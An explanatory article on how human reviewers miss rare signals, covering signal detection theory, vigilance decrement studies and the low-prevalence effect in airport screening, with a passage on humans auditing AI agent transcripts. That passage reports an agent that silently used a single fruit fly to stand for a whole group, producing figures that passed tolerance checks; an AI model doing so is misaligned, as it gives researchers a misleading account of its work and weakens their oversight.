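# How human reviewers miss rare signals in streams of alerts, logs and transcripts

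## What reviewers are asked to find and how misses are measured

Many jobs consist of searching a large amount of harmless material for the few things that matter. Airport screeners look for weapons in luggage, radiologists for tumours, security analysts for real intrusions among thousands of alerts, and lawyers for the relevant letter in a company's archive. More recently, people have begun to read the records of AI systems for actions the systems should not have taken. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s. Reviewers miss a good deal, and often neither they nor their employers know how much.

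Suppose a reviewer goes through a queue of 10,000 records, 10 of which matter, and marks each record as worth reporting or harmless. The 10 records are the signals, or targets, and their share of the queue, here 0.1%, is the prevalence. Reporting a signal is a hit, passing over one is a miss, and reporting a harmless record is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of the 10 signals that the reviewer reports, and the miss rate is the share the reviewer passes over. The false alarm rate is the share of the 9,990 harmless records that the reviewer reports. Doctors call the hit rate sensitivity and document reviewers call it recall, but many psychologists use "sensitivity" for the ability to tell signals from harmless items, which makes papers from different fields easy to misread.

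A prevalence of 0.1% is within the range reported for real screening tasks. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that about 0.3% of screening mammograms show a tumour, and an airport security report of one gun per 116,394 screenings.

### Watching, deciding and searching

Review can mean watching a continuous stream, judging one item after another, or searching within a long item. Reviewers fail at these tasks in different ways, so a finding about one may not apply to the others.

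Lifeguards, radar and sonar operators, and guards in front of camera screens all watch a continuous stream for a signal. Chan and Chan (2022) point out in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* that the signal is usually temporary, so a watcher who is slow misses it for good. They also note that watchers respond only when a signal appears and don't report its absence. This complicates measurement, because a stream has no natural count of harmless items to divide the false alarms by. Researchers either report the number of false alarms or cut the time into short intervals and treat each interval as an item.

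Reviewers clearing a queue take alerts, bags or documents one at a time and must decide on each one before moving to the next. The item usually stays available until the reviewer has finished with it, so the only time limits are those set by the reviewer or the employer's quota. Every harmless item gets an explicit verdict, so the false alarm rate is well defined.

Reviewers have to search within an item when it is too large to take in at a glance, such as an X-ray image of a packed suitcase or a two-hundred-page contract. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, describe baggage inspection as search followed by decision. A screener can fail at either step, by never looking at the part of the image where a knife is or by looking straight at the knife and taking it for something else. Unlike a watcher,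 a searcher must also decide when to stop and declare the item clean, and will miss anything in the part left unsearched.

Researchers can record how much of a page or screen a person has looked at, because the eyes take it in one spot at a time. They jump about three times a second and rest between jumps for some 200 to 300 milliseconds. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, a research review, explains that vision is largely suppressed during the jumps, so people take in useful detail only during the rests, which are called fixations. Sharp vision covers only about the central two degrees of the visual field, a patch about two centimetres wide on a screen at desk distance. Scanning means moving the eyes so that these patches together cover the whole page or screen. A reviewer who never fixates near a signal will in effect not see it.

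Auditing the work of AI agents combines the queue with the search. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes a goal and pursues it by running commands, opening files or using websites. It leaves behind a transcript: the full record of its messages, reasoning text, commands and results in one run. The auditor has many transcripts to decide on and has to search inside each. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, give an idea of the size. In a run they describe, five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to do it, and the log came to 7,230 words. A queue of 10,000 transcripts of that length would hold about 72 million words, or some 4,800 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, so in practice the auditor will skim. (Someone who follows an agent live,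 with a finger on the pause button, is watching a stream, and Passi and Singh treat that as a separate practice with its own difficulties.)

### Signal detection theory

The hit rate alone cannot show why a reviewer missed something. If it falls from 84% to 50%, the reviewer may have become worse at telling signals from harmless records, or may tell them apart as well as before but have become more reluctant to report. Better training or a clearer display might help with the first problem but would do little for the second. Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this separation the theory's major contribution to psychology.

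The theory assumes that every record gives the reviewer some amount of evidence, or degree of suspicion, that it is a signal. Signals arouse more suspicion than harmless records on average, but some harmless records look alarming, some signals look dull, and the reviewer's own attention adds further variation. A plot of how often each level of suspicion occurs shows two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for harmless records and another, farther to the right, for signals. The reviewer sets a threshold level of suspicion and reports every record that exceeds it.

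Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of such a curve). At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, or c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive when the reviewer demands more evidence than a neutral judge would, and negative when the reviewer demands less.

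The rates follow from the geometry. Put the midpoint at zero, so that the harmless curve peaks at −d′/2 and the signal curve at +d′/2, with the threshold at c. The hit rate is the share of the signal curve that lies to the right of c, and the false alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve that lies to the right of c:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. Stanislaw and Todorov work through an example with d′ = 2 and c = −0.5. The formulas give a hit rate of Φ(1.5) = 0.9332 and a false alarm rate of Φ(−0.5) = 0.3085, which match their published values. Researchers invert the formulas to calculate d′ and c from a reviewer's record. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false alarm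 rate), and c is the negative of the average of those two z values.

If the reviewer of the 10,000 records has a discriminability of 2 and a neutral criterion (c = 0), the hit rate is Φ(1), or 84%. The false alarm rate is Φ(−1), or just under 16%, which is about 1,585 of the 9,990 harmless records. After a week of chasing these false alarms, the reviewer becomes stricter about what to flag, and c rises to 1. False alarms then fall to about 227, but the hit rate also falls, to Φ(0), or 50%.

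| d′ | c | Signals found, of 10 | Signals missed | False alarms, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1,585 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 227 |
| 2 | −1.33 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 6,287 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 3,082 |

(The fractions are averages over many such queues.) Misses more than triple from the first row to the second, although the reviewer can tell signals from harmless records equally well in both. In the third row, discriminability is still the same, but to catch 99% of the signals the reviewer has to report well over half the queue. In the last row, discriminability is lower while the criterion is still neutral, and both misses and false alarms rise. A stricter criterion and a loss of discriminability both lower hits, but the first lowers false alarms and the second raises them, so the false alarm rate is needed to tell them apart.

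A reviewer can have a high criterion without being lazy. If a reviewer wants only to minimize errors and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best criterion depends on how rare signals are. With 999 harmless records for every signal, the reviewer does best to report a record only if its appearance is at least 999 times as likely to come from a signal as from a harmless record. At d′ = 2 this means a criterion of about 3.5, and a reviewer who adopts it finds fewer than one signal in a hundred. The neutral criterion is best only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Rarity alone is therefore a reason to report less, which is one proposed explanation of the low-prevalence effect, the rise in miss rate when signals become rare.

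The share of correct verdicts is useless as a measure here. In the example, it rises from 84% to almost 98% when the reviewer moves from c = 0 to c = 1, even though the reviewer loses a third of the signals. Someone who clears all 10,000 records unread scores 99.9%.

Some of the theory's limits matter most for rare signals. Its formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. Sterchi and colleagues argue that in X-ray inspection the signal curve is wider, because prohibited items vary greatly in how hard they are to spot. The usual d′ then changes even when only the criterion has moved, and it can make a screener who flags few bags look more discerning than an equally able one who flags many. The researchers recommend also calculating a variant of d′ that allows for the unequal widths.

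With only ten signals, each hit or miss changes the hit rate by ten percentage points, and a reviewer who happens to find all ten can get an infinite d′. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, adding 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of signals and the number of non-signals, before calculating the rates. False alarms may also be so few that they cannot fall any further. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) warn in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion then cannot be distinguished from a loss of discriminability, and that many studies of long watches have this problem.

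d′ describes how a reviewer judges evidence they have seen, but in a long transcript they never see some of it. If an auditor reads only 70% of the passages where a signal might sit, and recognises 84% of the signals in those passages, the overall hit rate is about 59%. Relaxing the criterion cannot recover signals in the passages the auditor didn't read.

### Why misses go unseen

Reviewers learn of a false alarm because someone opens the record, spends twenty minutes on it and finds nothing. A missed signal goes into the same pile as the records they rightly cleared, and looks just like them. In the example with c = 1, that pile holds 9,768 records, of which 5 are signals.

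The reviewer's own output, 232 reports of which 5 are correct, does not show that five signals were missed. The reviewer could have produced the same output by finding all the signals in a queue that held 5, or by finding 5 in a queue that held 50. Calculating the hit rate requires the total number of signals, which the review does not supply. The airport figure of one gun reported per 116,394 screenings has the same gap because it counts only the guns found. Becker and colleagues note that the true prevalence of weapons in luggage is unknown.

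The results an employer can see also tend to make the stricter reviewer look better. A reviewer at c = 1 misses half the signals but sends up fewer useless reports, and one report in 46 is a real signal, compared with about one in 190 at c = 0.

Counting misses requires a record, independent of the reviewer, of which items contain the signal. This record can come from three sources: later outcomes, a second review, or seeded items.

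Later outcomes are the most natural way to find misses. A tumour that a radiologist overlooked grows until the patient has symptoms, or a stolen database turns up for sale, and someone goes back to the old image or logs. This evidence comes from real signals in real conditions, but it can arrive months or years late, when the reviewer can no longer learn much from it. It also covers only the misses that eventually did visible harm, so if an intruder looked around and left quietly, the record is still counted as correctly cleared.

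In a second review, another person examines material that the first reviewer has cleared. This can reveal problems like one in Passi and Singh's fieldwork, where a computational biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's figures fell within the accepted tolerance, and the researchers discovered only by going through its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, whose average happened to be close. The law sometimes requires a second review. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for fields such as policing and border control.

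When missed signals are rare, a second review must cover many records to find them. If a supervisor draws 500 records at random from the 9,768 that the reviewer cleared and reads them without error, there is about a 77% chance that the sample contains none of the five missed signals. The supervisor will then probably conclude that the review was sound. A second reader may also miss the same signals as the first, because a signal that looks dull to one person is apt to look dull to another.

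When one of the two readers is software, the human reader tends to defer to it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a flag, instead of checking for oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments on it. The absence of a flag matters most for rare signals. A definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, covers both people who follow a machine's wrong advice and people who overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the second case, the second reader doesn't help because the person and the software miss the same record.

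Seeded items are known signals that somebody plants in the queue. In baggage screening, software can merge the image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a harmless bag. Because the number of planted items is known, the reviewer's hit rate on them can be calculated exactly. If the reviewer finds 50 of 100 planted signals, and 5 real ones along the way, a reasonable estimate is that the queue held about 10 real ones. The estimate depends on how closely the planted signals resemble the real ones, and it can't account for kinds of signal that nobody has thought of. Planting a hundred records in the queue of 10,000 also raises the prevalence of signals from 0.1% to 1.1%, and reviewers may search differently when they meet signals eleven times as often.

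## Radar operators and the clock test: detection falls with time on watch

During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. An operator on board watched a radar screen for hours, looking for the blip that meant a U-boat. The operators had long training and good reason to try hard, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research, but they still missed more blips as a flight went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

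Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler display. A six-inch pointer, like the hand of a clock, moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to report the double jump. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or one movement in 100. Some people watched for two hours without a break, some for one hour, and some for two half-hours with half an hour's rest between.

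The task was easy, but in the two-hour watch the hit rate dropped by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined slowly until the end. Other laboratories found the same pattern of decline at different hit rates. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces three curves from watches with about 30 signals an hour. One falls from about 85% to about 75%, while the other two start near 70% and finish just above 50%.

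Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In many tasks the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. It comes faster when the display is harder to read, and people looking for a particular digit in a stream of blurred ones get worse within five minutes. The decrement also occurs in jumping spiders. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, the spiders' rate of correct detections fell from about 57% to 40% over about twelve minutes, while people's fell from about 80% to 70%.

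### Breaks, partners and other remedies

Mackworth's watchers recovered completely after the half-hour rest. Telling watchers how they were doing also reduced or removed the decrement. In another version of the test, people watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone, and after an hour they got a call encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their hit rate overall, but it rose sharply once the call came. Klein and Feltmate credit this rise to the interruption, but the call also delivered encouragement, so the experiment cannot show which one raised the hit rate. In a further version, Mackworth told watchers to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone. The aircraft entered the zone after an hour, but this made no difference to their performance.

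Bergum and Lehr (1963) compared many more remedies in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, a report on 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 red lamps, which lit one after another at about four a second, and watched for the signal, a lamp that failed to light.

Short breaks were the most effective remedy for a person watching alone. Groups of 20 trainees watched for 90 minutes, either without a pause or with a ten-minute break outside the booth after each of the first two half-hours. The hit rate stayed nearly level for the trainees who took breaks, but fell and stayed down for the others. This happened whether there were 24 signals an hour or only 6.

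The hit rate also stayed high for 90 minutes when Bergum and Lehr had two people watch the display together, let them talk about the signals and scored them as a pair. Much of that gain may come from having two chances to catch each signal. If each watcher finds 70% of the signals, and they miss signals independently, the pair will find 91%. Trainees who shared a booth but had to find signals on their own did not do reliably better than trainees who sat alone.

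In the last experiment, some pairs worked for 150 minutes, and each partner had four ten-minute breaks, staggered so that one of them was always watching. Their hit rate fell only slightly. Pairs who had no breaks but had a sergeant looking in on them did about as well, perhaps because staggered breaks leave one person alone at the display for much of the time. Every group in this experiment had some remedy, so it can't show how much each combination improved detection.

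Feedback did less here than Mackworth's results would suggest. Green and red lights that showed trainees whether they had caught or missed each signal did not reliably improve detection over an hour. Paying 20 cents for each signal found and deducting 20 cents for each one missed raised the hit rate only for the first 20 minutes. When the payments stopped, the hit rate of the trainees who had received them fell below that of trainees who had never been paid. Visits from a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant, about four in 135 minutes, raised hits throughout the watch, but the visitors also pointed out missed signals, so they provided feedback as well as supervision.

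When trainees were told how long the watch would last and were allowed to keep a timepiece, their hit rate rose by 18% between the fourth and the final 25-minute period. Trainees who did not know when the watch would end showed no such rise.

Bergum and Lehr measured hits and response times but left false alarms out of their analyses. A remedy could therefore have worked by making trainees more willing to press the button. The pay scheme in particular encouraged this, since false alarms carried no penalty.

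None of these experiments establishes a universal limit on the length of a watch. Half an hour followed by ten minutes' rest worked for the lamps. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty grew slower to spot pop-up targets, and the researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less. All of these tasks used signals that soon disappeared. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. This limits how far the clock test applies to people clearing a queue, where items stay until someone reviews them.

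### Stricter watchers or worse ones

Mackworth's hit rates cannot show whether the watchers became less able to tell signals from non-signals or only raised their criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a signal. Broadbent suspected they had raised their criterion, and at a symposium in 1961 he noted that in several studies false alarms had fallen along with hits. He had to explain signal detection theory to the other participants at the blackboard.

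The first experiments to use the theory gave conflicting results. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found in 1963 that the criterion rose during a watch while d′ held steady. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that d′ fell. Mackworth and Taylor's watchers looked for occasional brief pauses in a smoothly moving clock hand and had to make a judgment every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less.

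Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies proposed in 1977 that whether d′ falls depends on the task. They sorted tasks partly by whether the watcher has to remember what a normal event looks like. In a simultaneous task, the watcher can make the comparison side by side, as when checking whether one of two lights is dimmer than the other. Noticing that both lights are dimmer than usual is a successive task, because the watcher has to remember their normal brightness. Parasuraman and Davies also sorted tasks by event rate, the number of events the watcher must inspect per minute, including those that aren't signals. In the studies they reviewed, d′ fell only in some successive tasks with a high event rate, roughly one event every 2.5 seconds or faster.

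Parasuraman then tested the pattern with sounds. Some listeners had to detect a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could do from that burst alone. Others heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder than the rest. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, with the same share of signals at both speeds. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, as they would if the criterion rose, but d′ fell only for those listening for louder tones at the faster rate.

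In a 1995 meta-analysis, Judi See and colleagues statistically pooled the results of 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, which covered 138 conditions. They divided the drop in discriminability between the first and last parts of each watch by a measure of the data's variability. The average drop on this scale was 0.73 and the median was 0.55, and the great majority of conditions showed some loss. See and colleagues concluded that watchers lose discriminability in many more tasks than Parasuraman and Davies had supposed.

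The predicted loss also depended on the type of signal. When people compared something physical, such as brightness or loudness, with a remembered standard, the loss grew from almost nothing at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. When they compared letters or digits side by side, it also grew with event rate, but only to about 0.5. Losses were slightly smaller at faster event rates when people compared physical qualities side by side, or letters or digits from memory. Memory, speed and signal type therefore interact, which makes the finding harder to apply to an untested job than the simple rule of memory plus speed.

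### How a criterion shift can look like lost discriminability

In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek challenged the measurements behind such findings. They argued that false alarms in many watch tasks are already too rare to fall further (a floor effect), so a rising criterion lowers only the hits, which reduces the calculated d′.

Suppose a watcher has a true d′ of 4 throughout and sees 200 harmless events in each half of the watch. The criterion rises from 1 in the first half to 1.5 in the second, so the hit rate drops from 84% to 69%. The expected number of false alarms falls from about 0.3 to 0.05, so the researcher will most likely record none in either half. With the usual correction for zero counts, the measured d′ falls from 3.8 to 3.3, although the watcher can tell signals from harmless events just as well as before.

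To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues needed a task with more false alarms. They showed people words and asked them to respond to those naming four-legged animals. For one group, the other words all named ordinary objects. For a second group, some of the other words were lures, which named animals without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. Both discriminability and willingness to respond seemed to fall when the researchers counted false alarms to every kind of word, but only willingness to respond fell when they compared targets with lures alone.

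Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) rejected this conclusion in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. They objected that lures turn a task with two kinds of event into one with three. People must then separate objects from lures and lures from targets, so a d′ calculated from two of the three groups doesn't describe the whole decision. They also objected that people did the 12-minute task online, wherever they liked, and that judging the meaning of words differs from judging brightness or loudness. Finally, they argued that zero false alarms distort both the measured criterion and the measured d′, and that this is therefore not a reason to doubt only the loss of discriminability.

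The objection about lures limits what a single experiment can show, but the point about zero counts leaves both measures in doubt and does not restore the older evidence for a loss of discriminability. Later data also support Thomson and colleagues on the floor effect. In a large study by Luna and colleagues, discriminability appeared to decline only among participants whose false alarm rate started close to zero. Klein and Feltmate accept that a floor effect can produce an apparent loss, but they think Thomson and colleagues passed over much of the literature and that dismissing the loss in every task goes too far.

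Lapses in attention can mislead in a similar way. A watcher with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%. If the same watcher stops paying attention for a fifth of the time and reports nothing during those lapses, the rates fall to 67% and 13%. The formulas then give a d′ of about 1.6 and a criterion of about 0.35, even though the watcher judges events the same way as before when paying attention.

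### Separating the causes with a psychometric curve

A way out is to use signals of many strengths and plot how often people report each one. The result, usually an S-shaped line, is called a psychometric curve. Suppose that watchers see pairs of dots and must report any pair that is farther apart than a standard distance. If x is the amount by which a pair exceeds the standard, the chance of a report is

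P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × Φ((x − μ)/σ)

The point at which the watcher starts to call a gap too wide is μ, which rises when the watcher adopts a stricter criterion. The spread σ is the noise in the watcher's judgment, which grows as discriminability falls. The watcher fails to respond to a share λ of events (the lapse rate) and responds to a share γ (the guess rate), regardless of what is on the screen. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

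The table starts with a watcher who has μ = 0, σ = 1 and no lapses or guesses, then changes one thing at a time.

| Change during the watch | Reports when gap is 1 unit too narrow | Reports when gap is 1 unit too wide | Reports when gap is 5 units too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Stricter criterion (μ = 1) | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| Lower discriminability (σ = 2) | 31% | 69% | 99% |
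| More lapses (λ = 0.1) | 14% | 76% | 90% |

All three changes reduce hits on the borderline signal in the middle column. A stricter criterion shifts the curve to the right, but the watcher still catches obvious signals. Lower discriminability flattens the curve and produces more false alarms on narrow gaps. Lapses lower the top of the curve, so the watcher misses one obvious signal in ten.

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) applied this method to 99 young adults. Between the first and last parts of the watch, the criterion rose, lapses became more frequent and discriminability fell. The loss of discriminability therefore seemed not to be an artifact of the floor problem, but it was only one of three mechanisms behind the decrement.

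A year later, Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, fitted such curves to existing data from 553 people who had to name the direction of an arrow, or press a different key if the arrow was slightly higher or lower than usual. The criterion and the lapse rate changed during the session, but discriminability did not. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember the standard, and that this memory became less precise while their eyesight did not get worse. That would fit the old finding about successive tasks.

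A further experiment makes this explanation less secure. In the preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, the researchers report on 356 people who judged whether two small marks were farther apart than a set distance. The marks appeared in moving visual noise, 40 times a minute, because the researchers wanted conditions that would encourage a loss of discriminability. They found decisive evidence against one. The criterion rose, lapses increased and guesses became rarer. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study that had seemed to show a loss, and traced it to a wrongly specified model. (A curve fitted without allowance for lapses, for example, comes out too flat when lapses increase.)

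The two larger samples therefore agree, and the evidence is now stronger for criterion shifts and lapses than for a general loss of discriminability. Discriminability could still fall in particular tasks, especially those where a watcher must remember a fine physical difference for a long time.

### Tired, bored or unwilling

The most widely cited explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the watcher can replace it. If so, a break should help by letting the supply recover, and a harder task should use it up sooner. Supporters point to the steeper declines in detection at fast event rates and to blood flow in the brain, which slows during a watch and slows more in tasks with a remembered standard. Watchers also rate the work as demanding, often more so than mental arithmetic. But a telephone message would not obviously restore the supply, and trainees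 who had used theirs up should not improve because the watch is nearly over. The latest psychometric results also fit poorly with the theory, which many supporters use to explain a loss of discriminability.

Others blame monotony. They argue that the task gives the mind too little to do, so attention drifts and the watcher responds mechanically or not at all. If so, even brief interruptions should help, and a more varied or involving task should produce a smaller decline. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. People monitoring between 6 and 36 sources at once have also shown little or no decline over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. But in another experiment, watchers with three displays began to decline from the first signal onward. Extra work can evidently either occupy the mind or overload it,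 and the theory gives no way to predict which.

Attention may also decline because watching takes effort and seems to bring little benefit. Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that watchers decide from moment to moment whether to attend to the display. On this view, a break helps by giving relief from the effort, and people should ease off sooner on harder tasks unless something makes the effort worthwhile. Supervision, encouragement and knowing that the end is near should all help even without rest, and in the experiments they did. Bergum and Lehr favoured a motivational explanation for much the same reasons, but in their own pay experiment the reward's effect wore off while the reward was still on offer, which is hard to explain by motivation.

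A simpler explanation for the rising criterion may be that people learn how rare the signals are. New watchers tend to expect too many signals, so they respond too often at first and adjust as the watch goes on. Craig found strong support for this in a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies. Learning explains why false alarms fall along with hits, and why people trained with frequent signals later do better than people trained with rare ones. It does not easily explain why breaks help, because a watcher who spends ten minutes outside the booth learns nothing about how often lamps fail.

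Exhaustion, boredom and reluctance all predict that breaks help, so the effect of breaks can't by itself show what causes the decrement. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* argues for changing expectations and mindless responding as causes, and against depleted resources. The two reviews from 2025 are more cautious. Hemmerich and colleagues find no single theory that explains the decrement across settings, and Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task. Klein and Feltmate want researchers to repeat the classification of tasks that Parasuraman and Davies began, using methods that low false alarm rates and lapses cannot distort. They also warn that the usual remedies for the measurement problem, such as provoking extra false alarms or asking for a confidence rating after every event, make laboratory tasks less like the jobs that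 prompted the research.

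## Airport screeners searching for rare weapons

Airport screeners look at an X-ray image of each bag and either let it through or send it for a hand search. About 50,000 people do this work for the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The Department of Homeland Security, quoted in HSToday, points out that every harmless bag screeners flag slows the queue. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) cites average inspection times of three to five seconds. As of 2015, American screeners spent at most 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray, although the origin of that limit was unclear.

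Vigilance researchers had already found that people are more likely to miss a signal when it is rare. But the signals in those studies were brief, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, so rarity would not necessarily matter as much in a picture that a searcher can take time to study.

### How much rarity costs

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) used an artificial baggage task to test whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Twelve people searched jumbles of overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. Each person's miss rate at 1% prevalence was a rough estimate, because a thousand displays contain only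 ten tools at that rate, but other researchers have since found the effect many times. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, TSA officers and drivers watching for road hazards.

In 2007 Wolfe's group switched to X-ray images of luggage, which are harder to search and produce more false alarms. When weapons became rare, searchers were less willing to report one, but their ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without stayed about the same. The group also tried seven changes to the task, including having two people search together and making searchers slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven raised the hit rate for rare targets, and it also raised false alarms.

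The group later tested 125 newly trained TSA officers, who searched simulated bags in five blocks. Weapons appeared in at most 5% of the bags in the first three blocks and the last one, and in half of the bags in the fourth. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers were better at finding threats when there were more of them. But the fourth block was also the only one in which officers learned after each bag whether they had been right, and by then they had practiced on three blocks. Trained screeners are evidently still affected by rarity, but this design can't show how much of the difference rarity caused.

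Real weapons appear in far fewer than 1% of bags, and laboratory volunteers would not search enough bags to study targets that rare. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs of Duke University instead used an app called Airport Scanner, whose players search simulated X-rays of carry-on luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the app supplied data from about 200 million searches. Thirty of the items each appeared in less than 0.15% of searches, and players found them only 27% of the time when they appeared, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches.

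Mitroff concludes that searchers are sensitive to how often each item appears. Thirty items that each appear in up to 0.15% of bags could together appear in up to 4.5%, so a searcher may encounter forbidden items fairly often and still miss most of the unusual ones. He compares this to mammography, where about one examination in a hundred may show cancer but any given sign of it can be ten times rarer.

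Some of the difference between 27% and 92% may come from the difficulty of the rare items and players' inexperience with them. Mitroff and Biggs used a commercial game and did not assign items to be common or rare at random, so the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Players also had little chance to learn what the rare items looked like.

### Two thresholds

Most researchers still start from an account that Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed in 2010, in which rarity changes a searcher's criterion and quitting threshold. A screener examines the objects in a bag one at a time and flags the bag if an object resembles a weapon strongly enough to exceed the criterion. If none does, the screener clears the bag once the search has lasted as long as the quitting threshold allows. When weapons are rare, the criterion rises, so the screener is more likely to mistake a gun seen from an odd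 angle for something else. The quitting threshold also falls, so the screener clears the bag with more of it unexamined.

A screener's hit rate is roughly the share of weapons they look at times the share of those they recognise, as with the auditor who reads only part of a transcript. Suppose that when weapons are common, a screener looks at 97% of them and recognises 96% of those, giving a hit rate of 93%. If the two shares fall to 85% and 82% when weapons become rare, the hit rate drops to 70%. These invented figures reproduce the 2005 miss rates of 7% and 30%, but others would too. A screener who still looked at 97% of the weapons but recognised only 72% of those would also miss 30%. Eye tracking can help to distinguish failures to look from failures to recognise, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers fixate fewer objects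 as targets become rarer.

People may give up a search sooner when weapons are rare because they adjust their speed to their results. Wolfe and colleagues suggested in 2005 that people search for less and less time as they correctly clear one display after another. Mistakes tend to slow them down again, but they have few chances to miss a weapon when weapons are rare.

Two experiments fit the two-threshold account better than the simpler explanation that people speed up their most frequent answer and so make more mistakes. In the first, Wolfe and Van Wert put weapons in 98% of the bags. Their abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, reports that false alarms rose and people took much longer to declare a bag clean, but the frequent "weapon" answers did not become faster. In the second, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 bags. The criterion and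 the time spent on clean bags followed the wave, while d′ and the time taken to report a weapon did not.

Early quitting cannot explain every low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues found one in people watching a moving display, who never declare it clean and so have no search to end early. They attribute it to a higher activation threshold, meaning that an item has to look more like a target before the searcher responds to it.

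### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff suspected, more hopefully, that many searchers do see the rare target, but by then have already pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Half of them could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next display. Nobody received feedback, but before each set of 200 displays they all saw a notice saying whether tools would be common or rare.

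| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed with the key, before corrections | Missed with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools appeared in 2% of displays, people who could correct their answers fixed well over half of their misses. People who couldn't correct their answers also seemed to notice some of their mistakes, because they slowed down by about 160 milliseconds right after missing a tool, even though nobody had told them they had missed it. They had been answering faster before the tools they missed than before the ones they found.

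Fleck and Mitroff's experiment is too weak to support their conclusion that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct them. The miss rate after corrections still rose from 4% to 10%, and a comparison among ten people could easily fail to confirm a real rise of that size. The tools were also easy to recognise, since false alarms stayed below 1% throughout. Someone who mistakes a knife seen edge-on for a pen will not realise it a moment later and correct the answer.

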